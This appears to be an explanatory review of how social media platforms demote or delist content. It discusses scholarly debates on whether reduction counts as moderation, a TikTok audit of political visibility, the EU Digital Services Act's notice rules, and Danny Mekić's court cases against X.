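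Suppose, with invented numbers and a simpler system than the real one, that a Like was worth one point and an "Angry" reaction three. A post with 40 of each would score 160 and beat a post with 100 Likes. Once Facebook cut "Angry" to zero, the first post would score 40 and fall behind. Facebook made the change because it wanted less of a certain kind of content, and the post would lose reach. But no classifier flagged the post and no penalty was applied to its score, so under Leerssen's definition Facebook did not demote it. Howard's test might well count the change, because Facebook was acting on a judgement about bad content, though not about that post.

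Leerssen raises the example himself and still thinks his definition is useful. Changing the value of a reaction affects posts only indirectly, through how people respond to them. A later penalty can single out a topic or viewpoint, so he sees a greater danger of censorship there. He also warns that platforms might respond to rules on demotion by moving their most controversial decisions into parts of the system that the rules don't cover.

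Both Gillespie and Leerssen can be right if they are answering different questions. Someone studying how Facebook influences public debate should look at the "Angry" reaction and the cut in political content as well as penalties on particular posts. A user needs an individual notice mainly when the company has made a decision about their post or account. For a change that affects everyone who writes about politics, a public explanation would be more useful than millions of identical notices.

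### Viral spread as the normal state

When Leerssen takes the engagement score as a post's ordinary treatment, he also adopts an assumption that worries Gillespie, whose warning about it he quotes. Gillespie suspects that reduction will make people more accepting of the way social media already selects and circulates posts. Reduction corrects a system built for expansion. Gillespie credits the media scholar Wendy Chun with the idea that the expansion comes to seem natural, needing only occasional restraint. People who are arguing about which posts should go viral aren't asking whether posts should spread that way at all.

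Gillespie presents this as a suspicion and doesn't describe the system he would prefer. One familiar alternative is a feed that shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, though it would reward people who post constantly. His worry is still a useful check on the companies' account of reduction. Zuckerberg described a natural pattern of engagement that Facebook had to correct, but Facebook had itself chosen to rank posts by engagement.

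### Whether demotion is a milder remedy

People who agree that reduction is moderation disagree about how serious it is. Goldman (2021), in *New Article*, catalogued dozens of options between leaving a post up and removing it, many of which services had already tried. Demotion looks like one of the gentler ones. The researcher Renée DiResta goes further, suggesting with her well-known slogan "free speech is not free reach" that nobody has a right to an audience.

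Howard thinks demotion needs more justification than that. He imagines a law forcing platforms to demote every post that promotes Catholicism, or every post that supports the Labour Party. People would rightly object, and telling them that the posts were still online would not help. Howard accepts that governments are more dangerous than companies, but he argues that the big platforms have so much influence on public debate, and so often describe themselves as places for free speech, that they should have to justify their demotion policies too.

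Howard and Beatriz Kira wrote a paper arguing that platforms should often demote harmful content instead of removing it. On the podcast, Howard explains the five tests they take from international human rights law. A restriction must serve a legitimate aim, follow clear rules announced in advance, be able to achieve its aim, go no further than necessary, and have benefits that justify its harms. The Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, proposes a similar test for the measures platforms take against risks, partly because it fears that companies will restrict too much. Macdonald and Vaughan also assess whether the moderation of borderline content is necessary, proportionate and transparent, and whether it uses clear definitions.

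Howard thinks removing a post that claims climate change is natural would be unnecessary, because public debate can survive some false claims so long as they don't take over. He says much the same about posts promoting extreme fasting and about racially insensitive jokes, which he believes do harm mostly when people see a constant stream of them. On most platforms, removal also puts a strike on the user's account, which can lead to a suspension. He considers that too harsh for a minor offence.

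Howard acknowledges that these are guesses about harm that need evidence from social scientists. He also says the legitimate aim of demoting climate misinformation is to protect rational debate, but when he asks whether demotion can achieve its aim, he changes the aim to making the posts less visible. Demotion does that by definition, which doesn't show that it improves the debate.

A ranking penalty also poses a problem in the fasting example because it affects the keenest viewers least. Someone who has watched dozens of fasting videos could keep getting them, and that may be the person a platform most needs to protect. The platform might have to stop recommending the videos to that person altogether. Howard does recognise that demotion comes in many forms and that the right one depends on the aim.

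Emily McTernan, the podcast's host, puts a harder objection to Howard. Demotion may not prevent the harm if people can still find the content, and it is nearly the same as a ban if almost nobody can. She compares the second case to a state that lets an author publish a book but prints only a few copies and keeps them in a bunker. Howard agrees that severe demotion comes close to removal. His case for demotion as the milder remedy therefore applies only when a post keeps a reasonable chance of finding an audience, and a platform would have to know how strong its penalty was to make that case. The abstract of *Towards a normative framework for demotion of content*, a King's College London talk by Niklas Eder and Oversight Board member Paolo Carozza, describes the severe version, in which platforms "bury content without removing it".

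Leerssen doubts that demotion is milder than removal, even when the post loses fewer viewers. People usually find out about a removal but often can't detect a demotion, so they have less chance to challenge it. He calls this "reverse proportionality", because platforms use their least transparent methods on the most debatable cases. "Instead of a Ministry of Truth, we get a secret police," he writes. Howard could accept this argument against secret demotion, since he thinks the anger over shadowbanning came largely from platforms not telling people. Telling users about demotions would remove much of Leerssen's objection, but it would also make reduction more noticeable, and Gillespie thinks reduction appealed to platforms because it drew little attention.

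Gillespie concedes that, given how platforms had moderated until then, reduction "may be the most mature step platforms have yet taken", and that healthy public debate may require someone to curate it. But he says reduction avoids none of the problems of removal. A private company still decides what is acceptable, may be biased, and may affect some groups more than others. He thinks reduction gives companies even more power, because their judgements are hidden in small adjustments to the ranking. In principle they could use that power to quieten the voices that already dominate and make room for marginalised groups, but he thinks they probably won't.

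## Detecting reduction and holding platforms to account

Gillespie argues that reduction leaves almost no trace. When a platform deletes a video, anyone who follows a link to it can see that it is gone, but a reduced post stays up, and the author's only clue is a smaller audience than expected. Sex workers who suspect shadowbanning have had to gather their own evidence.

Reduction is harder to detect than even the original kind of shadowban, which hid a user from everyone else. Leerssen points out that with such a ban, all replies and likes stop at once, and the user can log out or ask a friend to look for the post. Reduction may only cause a dip in views, which could also come from bored followers, stronger competition, or a ranking change that affects everyone.

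Gillespie also describes a deeper problem, which is that measuring how much reach a post lost requires knowing how far it would otherwise have travelled. That depends on who saw it early, what else people were posting, what was in the news and how the platform had tuned its ranking then. Early differences grow as viewers bring in more viewers. "There is no 'normal' reach of content to measure against," he writes. He finds it "hard to imagine how platform companies would be transparent about reduction policies". Leerssen quotes him as calling such transparency "nearly impossible", but the published essay has the milder wording.

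Leerssen replies that a platform can still say whether it demoted a post, even if nobody can say by how much. That is enough for a notice, which a user needs before they can appeal.

The size of the loss still matters for damages, and for Howard's claim that demotion is milder than removal. Leerssen suggests estimating it roughly by comparing demoted and undemoted posts from the same accounts. A platform could get a better estimate by switching off a penalty for a random share of posts, much as Nextdoor switched on its filter for a random half of members. This would measure the penalty's average effect, but not how much any single post lost.

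Outsiders can sometimes detect delisting. Researchers built tools such as Shadowban.eu, which searched Twitter for an account to see whether it came up. There is no equally simple test for demotion, and Leerssen notes that a platform could lower a post gradually to avoid a suspicious drop.

### The TikTok audit

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey in which the most common ways people diagnosed their own shadowban were noticing falling engagement (44%) and checking from a second account (42%). Ibrahim and Girmay show that comparing view counts can mislead even researchers with a lot of data.

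From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded hourly public view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts, a total of 556,946 observations. They had already sorted the accounts into opposing sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. They measured reach as views per thousand followers. Too few accounts posted about immigration to support a conclusion.

When they pooled the hourly observations, TikTok seemed to be suppressing anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no difference, was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When they instead gave each account a single value, the median of its videos' peak reach, and compared accounts, the gap almost disappeared.

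| | Trump | Israel/Palestine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts compared | 31 | 25 |
| p-value, pooled hourly observations | Too small for the software to represent | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| p-value, accounts | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Size of the gap between accounts (Cliff's delta) | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 95% confidence interval for that gap | −0.34 to 0.49 | −0.41 to 0.51 |

The pooled test went wrong because it treated every hourly reading as new evidence. A video's view count at 3 p.m. is almost the same as at 2 p.m., so 99 readings of one video provide much less information than readings of 99 different videos. Ibrahim and Girmay calculated that their 173,050 observations of relevant videos, which came from only a few dozen accounts, carried about as much information as 960 independent videos. They also shuffled the political labels among accounts at random, so that any gap had to be due to chance. The pooled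 test still showed a significant gap 95% of the time, while the account-level test did so 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. The typical pro-Israel video was 128 hours old when the researchers first recorded it, while the typical pro-Palestinian one was less than an hour old, so it had had little time to collect views.

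The audit is strong evidence against the pooled method but weaker evidence about TikTok. Cliff's delta is the chance that an account on one side has more reach than an account on the other, minus the chance of the reverse. A delta of 0.4 would mean that pro-Trump accounts had more reach in 70 of every 100 comparisons, and the confidence intervals for both topics include that value. Ibrahim and Girmay write that they found no evidence of "moderate-to-large" suppression, but they can rule out only a very large gap.

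The result also does not rule out demotion of single posts. Suppose an account's five videos would get 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 views per thousand followers, but TikTok demotes the last one so heavily that it gets only 10. That video loses 93% of its audience, but the account's median falls only from 120 to 110. The researchers also compared individual videos, adjusting for account size and video age, and found no significant difference between the sides. That comparison would still miss a few scattered demotions, or a policy that affected both sides equally.

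They found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view, and they think keen audiences explain this better than suppression does. They accept that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression. A ranking penalty could produce high engagement per view, because the people who still see a demoted post are mostly those the system expects to like it. Ibrahim and Girmay say only the platform's own logs could separate demotion from audience behaviour.

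### Whether marginalised groups lose more

Gillespie worries that reduction will most hurt people whom other media already neglect. Traditional media often dismissed their work as low quality because it didn't look the way it was "supposed to", and he thinks platforms could easily do the same. He writes that early evidence suggests this is already happening. He also says nobody knows whether the effects of reduction differ between white nationalism, junk news, sex work and posts by people struggling with self-harm.

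The evidence for an unequal burden comes largely from the people affected. Gillespie cites research with sex workers who reported shadowbanning, and Leerssen adds reports from LGBT+ users and climate activists. A more recent survey by Are, of people who post pole-dancing content, also relies on what users say. Gillespie calls it "disheartening, even reprehensible" that the best evidence of reduction still comes from surveys of people who suspect it has happened to them.

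These reports are good evidence that many people in these groups lose reach unexpectedly and change what they post as a result. They are much weaker evidence of how often a platform caused the loss or whether other users lose reach as often. People who think a platform has wronged them may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

Independent tests haven't filled the gap. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a study by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes that repeatedly tested about 25,000 US Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. But a broad sample contains few sex workers or climate activists, so shadowbans could be rare overall and still common among them. The TikTok audit compared accounts on different political sides, including party organisations, militaries and news outlets. A direct test would compare similar accounts inside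 and outside an affected group, using the platform's own record of its penalties.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online services, defines moderation to include measures that affect the visibility of users' content, which is consistent with Gillespie's view. Its preamble mentions demotion in rankings and recommender systems. Leerssen describes the DSA as the first major law to regulate transparency about these measures.

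Article 17 requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons whenever it restricts their content for being illegal or against its terms. The statement must set out:

- what the platform did, and for how long where relevant
- the facts behind the decision, and whether software made it
- the law or rule the platform relied on
- how the user can appeal.

The user can then complain to the platform, go to an outside dispute body or sue. Leerssen reads Article 17 as effectively a ban on shadowbanning, because the platform has to tell the user about the restriction without being asked.

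Platforms say borderline content doesn't break their rules, so a company might argue that it doesn't have to give a statement of reasons for demoting a legal post that follows its terms. That argument looks weak if the terms provide for demotion, and Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to set out in their terms the restrictions they impose on users' content.

The main exemption is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Spammers who learn of a penalty can open new accounts or work out how to avoid detection, which is a reason not to tell them. Leerssen considers the exemption narrow. It does not cover political spam or bulk advertising that is annoying but truthful, and a new account with no followers gets the same rights as an established one. He suggests that a future law could separate notice from explanation, so that platforms would tell some users about a penalty without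 revealing how they detected the problem.

Notice can make a practical difference. YouTube creators once could not tell which of their videos the company had barred from earning advertising money. Leerssen writes that after YouTube began showing them in 2018, creators vigorously criticized decisions they saw as inconsistent and discriminatory. Some moved to other platforms or asked their viewers for donations.

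### Mekić v X

The first known ruling on Article 17 and shadowbanning concerned Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on X. In October 2023 he posted about criticism of a European proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation, and X restricted his whole account.

X later admitted to restricting Mekić's account in three ways, all forms of delisting. His account was no longer suggested when people tried to mention him, his posts disappeared from search results, and X stopped showing them in the timelines of people who didn't follow him. Mekić found out only because other users told him they couldn't find his account. He emailed X and got an automated reply. In January 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered the restriction and said that X had since found no violation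 and lifted it.

Mekić sued in a small-claims procedure without a lawyer. X did not defend the original decision. It mainly argued that it had broken neither its contract with him nor the DSA, but the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected each of these arguments.

| X's argument | The court's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Mekić could still use the main functions of the service. | He was entitled to expect the functions he lost as well. |
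| X's terms let it withdraw paid features at any time. | The terms were unfair under EU consumer law, so X could not rely on them. |
| X restricted an account, not specific posts. | Restricting a whole account also restricts the posts in it. |
| X had explained the restriction in three messages. | None met the requirements of Article 17, and X could not prove that one of them had arrived. |
| X handles too many posts to send such notices. | The DSA expects more of large platforms, not less. |

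The court awarded Mekić $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the time his account was restricted. His subscription was $9.68 a month, so the award covered just under six days. The court also ordered X to give him a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000.

Some commentators slightly overstated the ruling. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called it the first award of damages under the DSA, but the court awarded the $1.87 for breach of contract. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, wrote that the court declared X in violation of Articles 12 and 17. The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew the reason for the restriction and had claimed no harm from the breach.

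The ruling therefore leaves open what a platform owes someone for secretly reducing their reach, especially someone who pays nothing for the service. The sum could be much larger. Leerssen mentions a Belgian case in which the politician Tom Vandendriessche won €27,279.03 from Meta for wrongful and undisclosed visibility restrictions, but that case was decided under data-protection law and concerned events that predated the DSA.

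Mekić also had an unusually easy case to prove. Anyone could search for his account and see that it was missing, and X admitted the restrictions. Leerssen warns that a user whose posts merely appeared lower in other people's feeds might struggle to prove anything in court.

### The fight over X's internal notes

In a separate case, Mekić used the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, to demand the information X held about him. In July 2024 the Amsterdam court ordered X to explain the automated decision and hand over its labels and "reputation scores" for his account, as well as notes from Guano, its internal system for tracking moderation actions. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X faced a penalty of €4,000 a day if it failed to comply. X offered some of the information on condition that Mekić sign a non-disclosure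 agreement, and he refused. X then asked the court to lift or reduce the penalties, but the court declined, finding that X could have complied and had chosen not to.

X also released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, claiming they contained trade secrets. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected most of these redactions. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges read the full notes and considered X's objections section by section. X could not show, for example, how telling this user about its "not suitable for work" labels would help him get around its systems. The judges let X withhold employees' names. They also let it give only the day of each automated action, because bot operators could learn from exact times how quickly X reacts.

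In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling was enforceable immediately. In her view, it applied the existing right of access without changing it and made clear that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

The case supports Leerssen's reply to Gillespie, because X had a record of what it had done to the account. It also supports Leerssen's suspicion that platforms exaggerate the need for secrecy, since most of X's reasons for it failed when judges examined them one at a time. However, Leerssen isn't a detached observer, because he, Irion and Metikos wrote an expert opinion on the dispute, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*.

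Mekić's case took two and a half years from the restriction to the appeal ruling, and few users would go to that trouble over a restriction that X lifted within days.

### Which of Gillespie's complaints still hold

Gillespie wrote in 2022 that platforms did not document reduction or publish data on what they reduced or by how much, and that only Facebook had spelled out its policies. He also wrote that platforms' transparency obligations did not yet cover reduction, but in the European Union they now do.

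His statement that none of these interventions are reported is also out of date. The DSA requires online platforms to submit their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public database, and the database has a category for demotion. But demotions that companies don't report won't appear there. The database also doesn't record how many viewers a post lost, so Gillespie's complaint about missing data on the degree of reduction is still valid.

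In April 2023, X, then called Twitter, went further than private notice by announcing public labels for tweets whose reach it had limited, starting with those that may have broken its rule on hateful conduct. Readers can see such a label on a tweet, as can the person who posted it. Six months later, though, X restricted Mekić's entire account without telling him.

Article 14 of the DSA now covers the policies of every platform, not just Facebook, and the DSA requires platforms to describe the main factors their recommender systems use. Leerssen doubts that general descriptions will help most users, who rarely read terms and conditions, but he thinks experts and people making appeals could use them.

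In August 2024 Leerssen saw "a serious lack of compliance" with Article 17 across the major platforms, and pointed to many reports that platforms had restricted users, including Palestinian activists, without telling them. The European Commission was then investigating whether Facebook and Instagram had given users proper notice and a way to appeal when demoting political content. Leerssen thought the investigation important because regulators, unlike Mekić, can get the internal data needed to check how a platform treats all its users.
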